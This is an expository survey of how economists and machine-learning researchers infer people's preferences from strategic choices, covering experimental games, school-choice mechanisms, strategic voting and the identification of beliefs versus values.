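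Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied machine learning to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games. Earlier classifications had left between 16% and 32% of behaviour in groups such as "confused" or "other". Hausladen and colleagues instead allowed players to switch between a cooperative and a selfish intention, each with its own reward function, and classified 21.4% of people as "Switchers". This describes their behaviour more fully than calling it noise. But a confused player who tries different contributions to see what pays would also switch often, and her experiments would appear in the model as changes in what she wants.

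### Fairness and the fear of refusal

A selfish proposer in the ultimatum game may offer half for fear that the responder will refuse less. The dictator game removes this fear because one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse. Three of Manski's six proposers want only their own money, and as dictators they would give nothing, whatever they believe about responders. The other three care equally about both shares, and as dictators they would all give 6 of the 12 dollars.

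Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the ultimatum and dictator games in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* (1994). When real money was at stake, dictators offered considerably less than ultimatum proposers, so fairness alone could not explain offers in the ultimatum game. But many dictators still gave some money away. Andreoni considers this evidence of kindness, because the dictator game is too simple to cause much confusion.

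In a standard dictator game, one player decides how much money to give another and cannot give less than nothing, which may make dictators look generous. In a 2007 experiment, John List let some dictators take money from the other person as well as give it, and far fewer of them gave anything than when they could only give. If the givers had simply preferred sharing to keeping everything, the option to take should not have stopped them from giving. Some of them probably gave because they did not want to choose the most selfish option available.

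### Honesty and what the sender expects

Telling the truth can also be strategic. In *Deception* (2005), Uri Gneezy studied a game in which only the sender knows what two options pay. The sender tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which option will earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chooses. In one version, option A paid the sender $5 and the receiver $15, and option B paid the sender $15 and the receiver $5. A sender who wanted option B had to lie and hope the receiver believed it.

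Some people who dislike lying may really dislike taking money from the receiver. Gneezy therefore had other participants choose between the same options directly, with no message:

| Gain to the sender | Loss to the receiver | Lied | Chose the selfish option directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

In every version, people were much less willing to lie for the money than to take it openly, which suggests that they disliked lying itself. Dividing the third column by the fourth suggests that between 40% and 58% of those who preferred the selfish outcome would lie to get it. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik re-examined these results in 2009 and found them consistent with some people never lying and the rest lying whenever they prefer the result, so the size of the stakes may matter only by affecting which outcome people prefer.

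These conclusions assume that senders expected receivers to believe them. Let q be the probability that the receiver follows the message in the version with $10 at stake. A lie earns the sender 5 + 10q on average, and the truth earns 15 − 10q, so lying earns 20q − 10 more. Someone who cares only about her own money and her honesty, and who tells the truth, must value honesty at that amount or more:

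| Sender's belief that the receiver will follow | Extra money from lying | What a true message implies |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | $5.60 | Honesty is worth at least $5.60 to her |
| 50% | 0 | She does not positively enjoy lying |
| 30% | −$4.00 | Nothing about whether she values honesty |

In Gneezy's experiment, 78% of receivers followed the message, and most senders expected them to. But a sender who expects disbelief can use the truth to deceive. Matthias Sutter tested this in *Deception through Telling the Truth?!* (2009) by asking senders what they thought receivers would do. Many who sent a true message expected the receiver not to follow it, and Sutter counted them as deceivers. An analyst who measured honesty by the share of true messages would have inferred that they valued honesty. Likewise, a sender who lies and expects disbelief may be trying to help the receiver.

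### Cooperation that pays

When people meet repeatedly, a selfish person can cooperate now in order to gain later. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, players could cooperate by giving up 2 points so that their partner received 4. If both cooperated, each gained 2 points per round. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 4, and two defectors gained nothing.

Suppose there is a probability δ of another round after each one, and the partner cooperates until the player defects, then never cooperates again. A selfish player who always cooperates can expect a total of 2/(1 − δ). If she defects at once, she gets 4 and nothing afterwards. She should cooperate if

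**2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, so δ ≥ 1/2.**

If the 2 points gave the partner only 3, δ would have to be at least 2/3. The choice also depends on what she believes about her partner. Suppose the original payoffs apply, δ is 0.75, and the partner may be someone who always defects. Let q now be the probability that the partner is the cooperative type. Cooperating at first earns 8q − 2(1 − q) and defecting earns 4q, so a selfish player should cooperate if q is at least one third.

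In the experiment, pairs of players had at least 20 rounds together, and those who played only this game cooperated 78.6% of the time. They could have cooperated out of kindness, foresight or both. An analyst who treated each round as a separate game would have to attribute nearly all of the cooperation to kindness or mistakes.

Partners who cannot respond help to separate these motives. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, 2,118 people played with partners that followed fixed rules, which some participants believed were human. The odds of cooperating were about four times as high with a partner that copied the participant's last move as with one that chose at random. This fits the idea that people cooperate when it brings a reward. But the odds were also 2.6 times as high with a partner that always cooperated, even though participants would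 have lost nothing by defecting against it. They may have wanted to repay its cooperation or feared that it would stop.

Future rewards seem less important in public goods games with a known number of rounds. *Altruism, Reputation, and Noise in Linear Public Goods Experiments* found no prominent role for reputation. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni, people gave more when their group changed every round than when it stayed the same.

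### Kindness counted as a mistake

An analyst who assumes that everyone is selfish makes the opposite error and treats every gift as noise. In Andreoni's game, this analyst would estimate the precision of a player with an α of 0.2 at a fifth of its true value. If each token given became worth twice as much to the others, giving one would be worth 0.8 to her and cost her only 0.5, so she would want to give everything. The analyst would predict that she gives no more than before.

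Tests for confusion can also produce this error. In Andreoni's experiment, one student whose pay depended on rank gave nothing for the first half, then began giving all his tokens to "give others a chance", which the method counted as confusion. People may also give to computers out of a social habit that they do not switch off for an unusual partner. Burton-Chellew and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that the same habit could misfire in a one-off game with strangers, so laboratory games would still be a poor measure of what people want. Katuščák and Miklánek's alternative to filling in every answer required one form instead of eleven, so people with a real but weak preference for matching their partner may have chosen it.

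Random mistakes can also hide kindness when the selfish choice lies in the middle of the range, since people can then give too much or too little by mistake. Andreoni described an experiment of this kind in which some players paid a tax that went to the public good. Selfish players should have reduced their own gifts to offset the tax, leaving the total unchanged. Neither the taxed nor the untaxed players differed significantly from the selfish prediction, so a researcher who had run only one version would have found no sign of kindness. But the two groups differed significantly from each other, as they should if people care about others or enjoy giving.

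## Reading preferences from school applications and votes

A ranked list of schools or a vote for a candidate affects what a person gets, so it can be a strategic move, like a bid in an auction, even though it looks like a direct statement of what they want. Parents who know how the authorities will use their lists may do better by not giving their true ranking. Similarly, people who know how their ratings will shape an AI system may do better by not giving their true ratings.

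### A school list as a bet

Many cities have assigned school places by immediate acceptance, also called the Boston mechanism because Boston used it until 2005. Each family submits a ranked list of schools. In the first round, a school considers only the students who listed it first. If there are too many, it takes those with priority, such as siblings of current pupils, and draws lots among the rest. These places are final. In the second round, schools with places left consider the rejected students who listed them second, and so on. A popular school may fill up in the first round, leaving no place for a student who listed it second, even if she has priority.

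Suppose a family values school A at 10, school B at 8 and its fallback school at 0. If it lists A first, it has a 30% chance of getting A and otherwise gets the fallback. If it lists B first, it has a 90% chance of getting B. Listing A is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and listing B is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the family lists B first.

Someone who reads the list literally concludes that the family prefers B, which is false. An analyst who assumes that the family knows its chances and picks the best list learns only that

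0.9 v(B) ≥ 0.3 v(A), so **v(A) ≤ 3 v(B)**,

where v is the value of a school compared with the fallback. This is true, but it doesn't show which school the family prefers. If the family had listed A first, the analyst would have learned more, because A would have to be worth at least three times as much as B.

That inference can be wrong if the analyst's assumption about the family's beliefs is wrong. If the family wrongly thinks it has an 80% chance at A, listing A seems to be worth 8, so it lists A first. The analyst mistakes this optimism for a strong preference and infers that A is worth at least three times as much as B, when it is worth only 1.25 times as much. The literal reader, who was wrong before, now gets the order right.

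### What the lists meant in Cambridge

*Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2018) studied Cambridge, Massachusetts, where about 400 children a year applied for kindergarten places at 13 schools. The city assigned places by immediate acceptance, and families could list up to three schools. Children had priority at the two schools closest to home, but this priority helped much less at a popular school if the family didn't list that school first.

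The share of families listing a school first dropped by 5.75 percentage points at the distance where priority ended. If families listed schools truthfully, that share should fall smoothly with distance. The drop was 7.3 points at competitive schools and a statistically insignificant 2.1 points at the others. There was no drop between the closest and second-closest schools, where priority did not change. A drop could also occur without strategic listing if parents chose their homes to get priority at a school they liked, but Agarwal and Somaini found no sign of this in house prices or in where families lived.

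They then estimated how much families valued each school, measured in miles of travel. They reran the assignment many times with lists drawn at random from the real ones, to estimate each type of child's chances of admission with each possible list. Then they looked for values that would make the list each family submitted its best option. The results for one popular school, Graham & Parks, show how much the assumption about beliefs matters. The district reserved places for children from poorer families, who qualified for free or cheaper school lunches.

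| Assumption about families | Value to families paying for lunch | Value to free-lunch families |
|---|---|---|
| They list schools truthfully | 1.29 | 0.40 |
| They know their chances | 1.93 | −0.20 |
| They expect last year's chances | 1.89 | −0.19 |
| They don't know that chances differ by type of child | 1.85 | 0.47 |

*(Miles of travel, compared with the average school.)*

The Graham & Parks school rejected every paid-lunch child without priority, even those who listed it first, so many families who wanted it had good reason to list another school. Treating the lists as true preferences therefore underestimates the school's value to them. The school usually accepted every free-lunch child who applied, so if those families knew their chances, their few applications suggest they disliked it. If they wrongly thought it was hard to get into, they may have liked it but been discouraged from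 applying. The estimates for free-lunch families are imprecise, but their sign changes with the assumption about what families believed, even though the lists are the same.

Education researchers have treated the share of children who get their first choice as a measure of satisfaction. In Cambridge, 83% got the school they listed first. Agarwal and Somaini assume that families knew their chances of admission, and estimate that only 72% got the school they liked best.

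Treating every list as a best response can create its own errors. Many paid-lunch families listed competitive schools second or third, where they had almost no chance. If those lists were best responses, the families preferred having no place to attending one of the schools that would have accepted them. The same assumption implies that about half of the children had at most two schools they preferred to having no place, whereas a literal reading of the lists suggests that about half had five or more. Being left without a place was usually temporary, because Cambridge later found places for about 92% of these children. But some families may have wasted their lower choices. Although 97% of the lists could have been optimal, this is weak evidence against such mistakes, since almost any list is optimal for some set of values.

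### Which system families seem to prefer

The main alternative to immediate acceptance is deferred acceptance, in which schools accept children provisionally. A full school will drop a child it has accepted if one with higher priority applies in a later round. Listing a school second therefore doesn't weaken a child's claim to it, and families who can list as many schools as they like gain nothing by misreporting their preferences.

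Immediate acceptance tends to give places to the children whose families want them most, because families risk listing a competitive school first only if they want it enough. Whether this advantage outweighs the harm from strategic mistakes depends on the families' values and beliefs.

When Agarwal and Somaini treated the Cambridge lists as families' true preferences, they found that deferred acceptance would make the average child better off by the equivalent of 0.065 miles. When they assumed instead that families knew their chances of admission, they found that it would make the average child worse off by 0.078 miles. Both effects are tiny, at a little over 100 metres.

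Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell (2020), in *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, allowed families in Barcelona to differ in sophistication as well as preferences. They found that replacing immediate acceptance with deferred acceptance would cost families an average of 1,020 euros, while replacing it with top trading cycles, which in effect lets students exchange their priorities at different schools, would benefit them by an average of 460 euros.

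They estimated that over 94% of Barcelona families were strategic. Agarwal and Somaini fitted a model with both strategic and truthful families to the Cambridge data and classified only about 64% as strategic. These shares depend heavily on the models' assumptions, because a family that lists a competitive school first could be truthful, or strategic and very keen on the school. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and Somaini assumed that both kinds of family had the same distribution of preferences. If truthful families tended to like different schools from strategic ones, some of that difference in taste could show up in the estimates as a difference in sophistication.

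In this model, truthful families got their favourite school slightly more often than strategic ones (78.4% against 76.2%), because some strategic families gave up on popular schools. But truthful families got their second choice only about half as often as strategic ones.

### When families misjudge their chances

All these estimates rely on beliefs inferred from the rules and other families' lists. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, asked families about their beliefs directly. They studied applications to high schools in New Haven, Connecticut, which used immediate acceptance or a very similar system. Interviewers visited 417 families and asked which schools they would choose if certain of a place, and what chances of admission they thought various lists would have given them.

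Of the students who had applied, 32% had not listed their favourite school first. Co-op Arts was the favourite of 19.2% of students but came first on 10.9% of applications, while Engineering & Science was the favourite of 10.5% and came first on 21.6%. Co-op Arts was about twice as popular as Engineering & Science, but reading the applications literally would suggest the reverse.

Families' estimates of their admission chances were wrong by an average of 37 percentage points, so assuming correct beliefs would not have solved the problem. Families underestimated how much listing a school lower reduced their chances of getting in. About half of those who did not list their favourite school first gave that place to a school where their chances were even lower. An analyst who assumes they knew this will tend to conclude that they preferred the school they listed first.

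Families acted on their beliefs. Among students with the same true chances of admission, those in the most optimistic quarter were 17 percentage points more likely to list their favourite school first than those in the least optimistic quarter. True chances did not predict this choice among students with the same beliefs. How much students wanted their favourite also mattered. Of those who would have risked a place at their second choice for a chance at their favourite, 24% listed another school first, compared with 39% of those who would not.

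Using the surveyed beliefs, Kapor and colleagues estimated that switching to deferred acceptance would benefit the average student by the equivalent of traveling 3.9 fewer miles per trip. When they re-estimated preferences assuming that beliefs were correct, the switch appeared to make the average student worse off by the equivalent of 1.8 miles. These effects are much larger than in Cambridge, and a district that relied on the standard assumption would have kept the worse system.

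The interviews took place after families knew their results, so some may have misremembered what they had believed. Only 72% of applicants correctly recalled which school they had listed first, but excluding the rest didn't change the conclusions.

### When the truth is safe but the list still misleads

Under deferred acceptance, students have no reason to lie about their preferences, but they don't always have a reason to list every school they like. A student with low grades may leave a very selective school she loves off her list because she knows it will reject her, and she loses nothing by doing so. Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, call this "skipping the impossible".

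A simulation of deferred acceptance used 500 students, six schools and known preferences. Reading the students' lists literally meant assuming that they ranked schools in their true order and preferred every school they listed to any they omitted. The alternative was to assume only that each student ended up at her favourite among the schools whose entry standards she met. This second method ignores the lists and compares the school a student got with the others that would have accepted her, so schools that were out of reach don't affect what is inferred about her preferences.

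| School and rule | True value | Literal reading | Comparing only schools within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| School 3, lists limited to four | 1.00 | −2.08 | 1.05 |
| School 6, lists limited to four | 2.50 | 0.23 | 2.53 |
| School 3, no limit but a tiny cost per extra school | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| School 6, no limit but a tiny cost per extra school | 2.50 | 2.24 | 2.54 |

*(Average estimates, compared with School 1.)*

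The literal reading was badly wrong when students could list only four schools, because many left out schools they liked but were unlikely to get into. It was still somewhat wrong when the only obstacle was a penalty of one millionth of a unit per extra school. The alternative was right on average, but its estimates varied more between simulations because it ignores the information in the lists.

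Fack and colleagues found similar behaviour among 1,590 students applying to 11 high schools in southern Paris, who could list up to eight. Nearly all students with good enough marks for one of the four most selective schools listed that school, but the share fell quickly among those just below the entry standard. Under a literal reading, students valued the school with the highest standard at an average of 5.35 kilometres of travel more than the least selective school in the comparison. Under the other method, the difference was 7.28 kilometres. The literal estimates predicted students' assignments correctly only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for the other method.

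The better method requires that students can predict entry standards fairly well and that their marks are unrelated to any tastes the model leaves out. If students with high marks also liked selective schools for reasons the analyst couldn't observe, the estimates would be wrong.

Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues show in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* that families' beliefs about their admission chances influence how they search for schools before they write their lists, even when listing schools truthfully is safe. A family that feels sure of a place may stop looking, so researchers can't infer from its list what it would have thought of schools it never considered.

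Taking rankings literally is most reliable under deferred acceptance when families can easily list every school they would accept and think they have a chance at each, for example because a lottery held after the applications decides admission. It can also work under immediate acceptance where there is little competition. Agarwal and Somaini estimate that 96% of free-lunch children in Cambridge listed their true favourite first, compared with 80% of paid-lunch children. Even then, only the first choice is a good guide, because families have less reason to think carefully about choices they are unlikely to need.

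### Voting for someone other than the favourite

Voters face a similar problem when the candidate with the most votes wins and there are at least three candidates. A vote changes the result only if the leading candidates are tied or one vote apart. In the model that Kawai and Watanabe used in a 2010 draft of their study of Japanese elections, a vote for candidate k is worth

**½ Σ T(k, l) [u(k) − u(l)],**

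where the sum runs over the other candidates l, u is how much the voter values each candidate winning, and T(k, l) is how likely she thinks it is that a decisive vote would be between k and l. The half appears because one vote can turn a defeat into a tie or a tie into a win, but not a defeat into a win.

Suppose a voter values a liberal at 10, a centrist at 7 and a conservative at 0. In a conservative district, she thinks there is a 90% chance that a decisive vote would be between the centrist and the conservative, and a 5% chance for each of the other pairs. Voting for the liberal has an expected value of 0.33 and voting for the centrist 3.08, so she votes for the centrist. In a liberal district, she thinks the 90% chance is for the liberal and the conservative instead. Voting for the liberal then has an expected value of 4.58 and voting for the centrist 0.10, so she votes for the liberal.

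She is a strategic voter in both districts, because she considers when her vote would matter. She votes for someone other than her favourite only in the first district, which Kawai and Watanabe call misaligned voting. Her vote for the centrist shows only that the centrist is not her least favourite, since voting for the worst candidate can never help her.

Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimated in *Inferring Strategic Voting* that 63.4% to 84.9% of Japanese voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% voted for someone other than their favourite. They reported ranges because the same preferences can lead to several outcomes in the model, depending on which candidates voters expect to be in contention.

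Their method compares similar towns in different electoral districts. If everyone voted sincerely, two liberal towns with similar populations should vote alike, even if one is in a conservative district. If many people vote strategically, the towns may vote differently because their voters expect different contests. The method assumes that voters within a district share the same expectations, and the model must also account for differences in what the towns want. If liberals in conservative districts are more moderate in ways that the population data miss, the model's estimate of strategic voting could include the effect of their moderation.

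*Strategic Votes and Sincere Counterfactuals* (2017) uses a survey conducted after an election in Spain to infer how strategic voters would have voted sincerely, and puts strategic voting at about 2.19%. This is probably more comparable to the 1.4% to 4.2% in Japan who voted for someone other than their favourite than to the Japanese figure of 63.4% to 84.9% for strategic voting. Kawai and Watanabe note that earlier studies, which put strategic voting at 3% to 17%, had also measured this misaligned voting.

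If these low estimates are right, national vote totals reflect almost accurately which of the candidates standing people like best. They are much less reliable for measuring support for a small party whose supporters think it can't win. They are also much less reliable for predicting results under different rules, because many people who now vote for their favourite would switch if the contest changed. Even a few misaligned votes can change the result of a close race. In their 2010 draft, Kawai and Watanabe put misaligned voting slightly higher, at 2.4% to 5.5% of all voters, and estimated that fully sincere voting would have given one party 17 to 40 more of the 175 seats they studied and another party 20 to 45 fewer.

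## What data can separate values from beliefs and mistakes

Kawai and Watanabe could separate voters' preferences from their tactics only because similar towns were in districts with different electoral contests. Without a comparison of this kind, even a complete record of people's behaviour isn't enough to infer what they want.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this for one person acting alone. They describe the person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. The analyst knows what she would do in every situation and looks for the reward function and planner that together produce this behaviour.

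Even if the record covers an agent's behaviour in every situation, every reward function fits it, because the analyst can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed behaviour. More observations therefore can't narrow down the reward function.

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and three absurd explanations do very well:

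- The person wants nothing and acts by rote.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always picks what she wants least.

Each of these explanations is little longer than a description of the behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable explanation is longer, because it must specify the strength of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate than for wine.

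This last step is a conjecture and may be wrong, because human behaviour is very complex and people's real values and reasoning might be the shortest way to generate it. But that doesn't help with another of their examples, in which the analyst reverses all of the person's values and has the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. Ann, for example, would still play U 30% of the time if we changed the signs of all four payoffs and of her precision. We ruled this out only by taking three payoffs as known and assuming that she tends to choose what she wants.

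Assuming a particular way of reasoning does not solve the problem. Ledyard (1986), in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium*, assumed that players are in equilibrium and let the analyst change the sizes of their payoffs but not their ranking of the outcomes. He proved that almost any behaviour then fits, as long as nobody uses a dominated strategy, roughly one that is plainly worse than another. Suppose Ann chooses U or D and Ben chooses L or R. Ann's payoffs are 4 for D against R, 3 for U against L, 2 for D against L and 0 for U against R. If Ben plays L 60% of the time, she should play D. If the payoffs are instead 4, 3.9, 0.1 and 0, in the same order, she should play U, even though she ranks the outcomes the same way.

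Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions", which observation can't supply. These assumptions may be modest. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of them.

Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, show that a few assumptions can help separate values from beliefs. Their subjects traded coloured chips that they needed to cross a board. In earlier experiments, people had often offered more than they needed to, either from generosity or because they misjudged what the other player would accept. Ficici and Pfeffer assumed that a proposer values an offer by a weighted sum of both players' gains and believes the responder does too, but with different weights. They also assumed that the proposer chooses offers with logit noise.

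Under these assumptions, only one set of values and beliefs fits a proposer's behaviour across all possible offers. When she is almost certain that the responder will accept, improving the offer barely changes the chance of acceptance, so her choices among such offers reflect her values. Once her values are known, her choices among offers he might reject reveal her beliefs, which turned out to be slightly wrong. But the proof requires the weighted sum to hold even for extreme offers, which a real game may never include.

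### Asking people what they believe

Asking Ann how likely Ben is to play L gives the analyst b and leaves only x and λ unknown. Aguirregabiria and Jeon (2018), in *Firms' Beliefs and Learning*, note that assuming correct beliefs is attractive partly because researchers can then identify beliefs without a survey. Researchers did run a survey in New Haven, and its results reversed the conclusion about which school system was better. Gill and Rosokha also used stated beliefs to distinguish students who had chosen the same strategy but reasoned at different levels.

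The analyst still has to assume that Ann reports the belief she acted on. With λ at 1, x is 3.25 if she gave L a 60% chance but 2.50 if she gave it a 70% chance. Averaging several answers reduces the effect of the instability that Friedman and Ward found in stated beliefs, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the answers share.

### Changing beliefs without changing values

Sometimes a change in circumstances affects what Ann expects of Ben but not how much she wants each outcome. Economists call the assumption that it leaves her payoffs alone an exclusion restriction. To see why it helps, we can rewrite Ann's logit equation as a straight line in her belief:

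**ln( p / (1 − p) ) = λ[(x + 2)b − 4].**

Suppose the analyst observes her in three conditions:

| Condition | Ben plays L | Ann plays U |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 30% |
| Second | 80% | 55% |
| Third | 90% | 40% |

If Ann's beliefs were correct in the first two conditions, those two points fix the line, giving λ = 1 and x = 3.25. The analyst can then use her choices in the third condition to infer what she believed there. If she had expected L to be played 90% of the time, she would have played U 67% of the time. She played it only 40% of the time, so she must have expected L to be played about 68% of the time.

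An analyst who saw only the first and third conditions and assumed correct beliefs in both would infer an x of 1.40 and a λ of 0.43. Ann responded weakly because she underestimated how much Ben's behaviour had changed, but the analyst would conclude that Ben's behaviour mattered little to her.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, proved general versions of these results for games that unfold over time. With an exclusion restriction, the analyst can test whether players' beliefs are correct. If he also knows their beliefs at two values of the variable that shifts those beliefs, he can recover their beliefs at its other values, along with useful information about payoffs.

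They applied this to McDonald's and Burger King in the early years of fast food in Britain. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2019) describes the puzzle in the data: McDonald's responded to the number of Burger King stores when deciding whether to open a new store, but Burger King hardly responded to McDonald's. Taken at face value, this suggests that Burger King didn't mind the competition.

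Aguirregabiria and Magesan assumed that a rival's stores from the previous year do not directly affect a firm's profit this year, but do help predict what the rival will do. They also assumed that firms had correct beliefs in markets close to the rival's existing stores, and left beliefs elsewhere unrestricted. They found that beliefs were biased, and *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of the field, attributes the bias to Burger King. If they had assumed correct beliefs everywhere, they would have greatly underestimated the harm from competition.

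*Inference in Games Without Nash Equilibrium* (2018) found a similar error in a study of restaurant opening hours in China, where KFC had biased beliefs about McDonald's. It also shows that analysts can recover beliefs and payoffs, up to scale, when the number of available actions differs between games.

These methods fail if the assumptions behind them are wrong. For example, a rival's old stores might have affected profits directly by changing local eating habits. The test for correct beliefs also misses some consistent errors. Suppose Ann's belief is always halfway between the truth and 50%. Her log odds still form a straight line when plotted against Ben's actual frequencies, so the test doesn't detect the error, and the analyst infers an x of 1.91 instead of 3.25.

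Beliefs can also change as people gain experience. Aguirregabiria describes research on Britain's electricity market after deregulation. Firms' bids varied widely at first and became very stable after three years, although costs and demand hardly changed. The researchers attributed the early movements to firms learning about one another. Later bids are therefore a better guide to costs than early ones.

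### Payments and known costs

An experimenter can create an exclusion restriction by offering Ben a bonus for playing L and telling Ann about it. Ann should then expect Ben to play L more often, while her own payoffs stay the same unless she cares how much Ben earns. To separate Ann's precision from the scale of her payoffs, the experimenter can pay Ann herself.

If the analyst already knows the payoffs, choices reveal beliefs instead. Consider a supplier bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Let W(a) be the chance she thinks she has of winning with a bid of a, and c her cost. Her best bid satisfies

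**a − c = −W(a) / W′(a),**

where W′ is the rate at which her chance changes as she raises her bid. If her cost is 80 and she bids 100, she must think that raising the bid by 1 would cut her chance of winning by about a twentieth.

Aguirregabiria reports that Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller used cost data from the Texas electricity market to compare firms' actual bids with equilibrium bids. Large firms responded well to their rivals, but small firms offered too little power even when selling more would have been profitable. Without the cost data, an analyst who assumed best responses would probably have overestimated the small firms' costs. The cost data alone could not show whether these firms held wrong beliefs or calculated poorly. Hortaçsu and Puller also interviewed traders, and attributed the small firms' bids to limited strategic ability in their bidding departments.

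### When choices have later consequences

A further ambiguity appears when today's choice affects tomorrow's options. Suppose a firm values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's. Then suppose it costs the firm 9 more to enter a market, the firm earns 1 more in each later year that it stays, and it gets 10 more for the business when it leaves. If it enters and leaves a year later, it pays 9 more now and receives 10 more next year, which is worth 9 today. If it stays for ever, the extra yearly profits are also worth 9 today. Every plan is worth the same as before, so the firm's behaviour doesn't change.

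Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a basic problem for both economics and machine learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, no amount of data on the same environment can remove this ambiguity.

A change in how actions affect future conditions can help separate values from beliefs and mistakes. If half of all entrants now fail to open, entering costs 9 more but brings an expected benefit of only 4.5 in today's money, so the two versions of the firm will behave differently. Liu and Lin show that when payoffs are unrestricted, changes in rivals' behaviour cannot replace this kind of change, so paying rivals to behave differently would not remove the ambiguity.

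The analyst also needs variation in rivals' behaviour, but assumptions about payoffs can greatly reduce the amount required. With two market conditions and three rivals who each enter or stay out, the analyst needs at least 15 patterns of rival behaviour. This minimum falls to 7 if only the number of active rivals matters, and to 3 if each additional rival has the same effect. But if rivals' behaviour varies only a tenth as much, measuring the effect of one rival takes about 100 times as much data, and measuring an effect that depends on two rivals together takes about 10,000 times as much.

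### The same person in different company

When Ann plays alone, she has nobody to predict and nobody to be kind to. Suppose a machine picks L 60% of the time and she knows this. The experimenter then adds Ben in two stages, first as someone who earns money when U meets L, and then as the person who chooses. With λ at 1, her choices might look like this:

| Who picks L or R | Does Ben earn money? | Ann plays U | What the analyst infers |
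|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | No | 17% | x is 2 when only her own gain counts |
| Machine | Yes | 30% | x is 3.25, so Ben's gain adds 1.25 |
| Ben | Yes | 20% | She expects Ben to play L half the time |

This design separates her self-interest, her concern for Ben and her belief about him. It depends on her choosing equally carefully throughout and not caring whether a person or a machine decides, which the experiments with computer partners give some reason to doubt.

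Outside a laboratory, an observer can rarely remove the other people but may be able to see the same person in several groups. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* models an agent's total reward as her own reward plus α times the average reward of the others in her group. Suppose helping Ben gives him 2 and helping Carol gives her 6, and Ann's choices show that her total reward is −0.2 from helping Ben and 0.6 from helping Carol. Carol's extra 4 raises Ann's total reward by 0.8, so α is 0.2 and helping lowers Ann's own reward by 0.6.

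In the paper's setting, the analyst must infer the other agents' rewards too. Observing agents in different groups makes this possible because a set of rewards that explains an agent's behaviour in one group may fail to explain it in another. The proof covers agents in a quantal response equilibrium whose precision the analyst knows. Seeing every agent in two suitably different groups is enough, even if the analyst doesn't know how altruistic they are. Three people who meet in pairs can satisfy this condition, since each appears in two of the three pairs.

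The model assumes that the agents know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Someone who is kind to friends and indifferent to strangers would violate the second assumption. In simulations, the method recovered both rewards and altruism accurately. When the researchers tried to design more altruistic behaviour from estimates that mixed the two, the resulting behaviour could be hostile.

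### Reporting a range

When none of this is possible, the analyst can assume less and accept a range of possible values for x. If he assumes only that Ann best-responds to some belief, which may be wrong, then x must be at least 2, because she sometimes plays U and U is never her better action when x is lower. There is no upper limit on x, because she might have thought L very unlikely whenever she played D.

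In 2008, Andres Aradillas-Lopez and Elie Tamer studied assumptions that require players to be rational and to expect some degree of rationality from others, but not to have correct beliefs. Grundl and Zhu (2019) note in *Robust Inference in First-Price Auctions* that, in first-price auctions, this approach bounds the distribution of values on only one side.

Grundl and Zhu use the overbidding found in experiments to set lower and upper limits on each bidder's value. They assume that nobody bids less than the risk-neutral best response to the other bids, or more than her own value. Her value must then lie between her bid and the standard Nash estimate. In the earlier three-bidder auction where everyone bid 0.8 of her value, the person who bid 16 must have a value between 16 and 24, and her true value was 20. The analyst doesn't need to know whether she overbid because of risk aversion, the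 thrill of winning or a mistaken belief.

Auctions with different numbers of bidders can narrow the range of inferred values if values do not depend on the number of bidders. For someone with a value of 20 who bid like the average MBA student in the earlier experiment, the inferred range is about 16.2 to 24.3 from the three-bidder auctions and 17.4 to 20.9 from the six-bidder auctions. Grundl and Zhu tested their method on the students' bids. With six bidders, 28% of the bids were below the best response, which violates the assumption, but the ranges still contained the true distribution of values.

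Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. Grundl and Zhu simulated two-bidder auctions with values between 0 and 1, added data from auctions with seven bidders, and asked what minimum price the seller should set. When bidders overbid, the best minimum price lay between 0 and 0.23. This rules out the price recommended by the standard method, which was above 0.23, but leaves open whether the seller should set a minimum at all. A seller who has to choose could pick the price with the highest guaranteed profit, though this may reduce profit if the worst case is unlikely.

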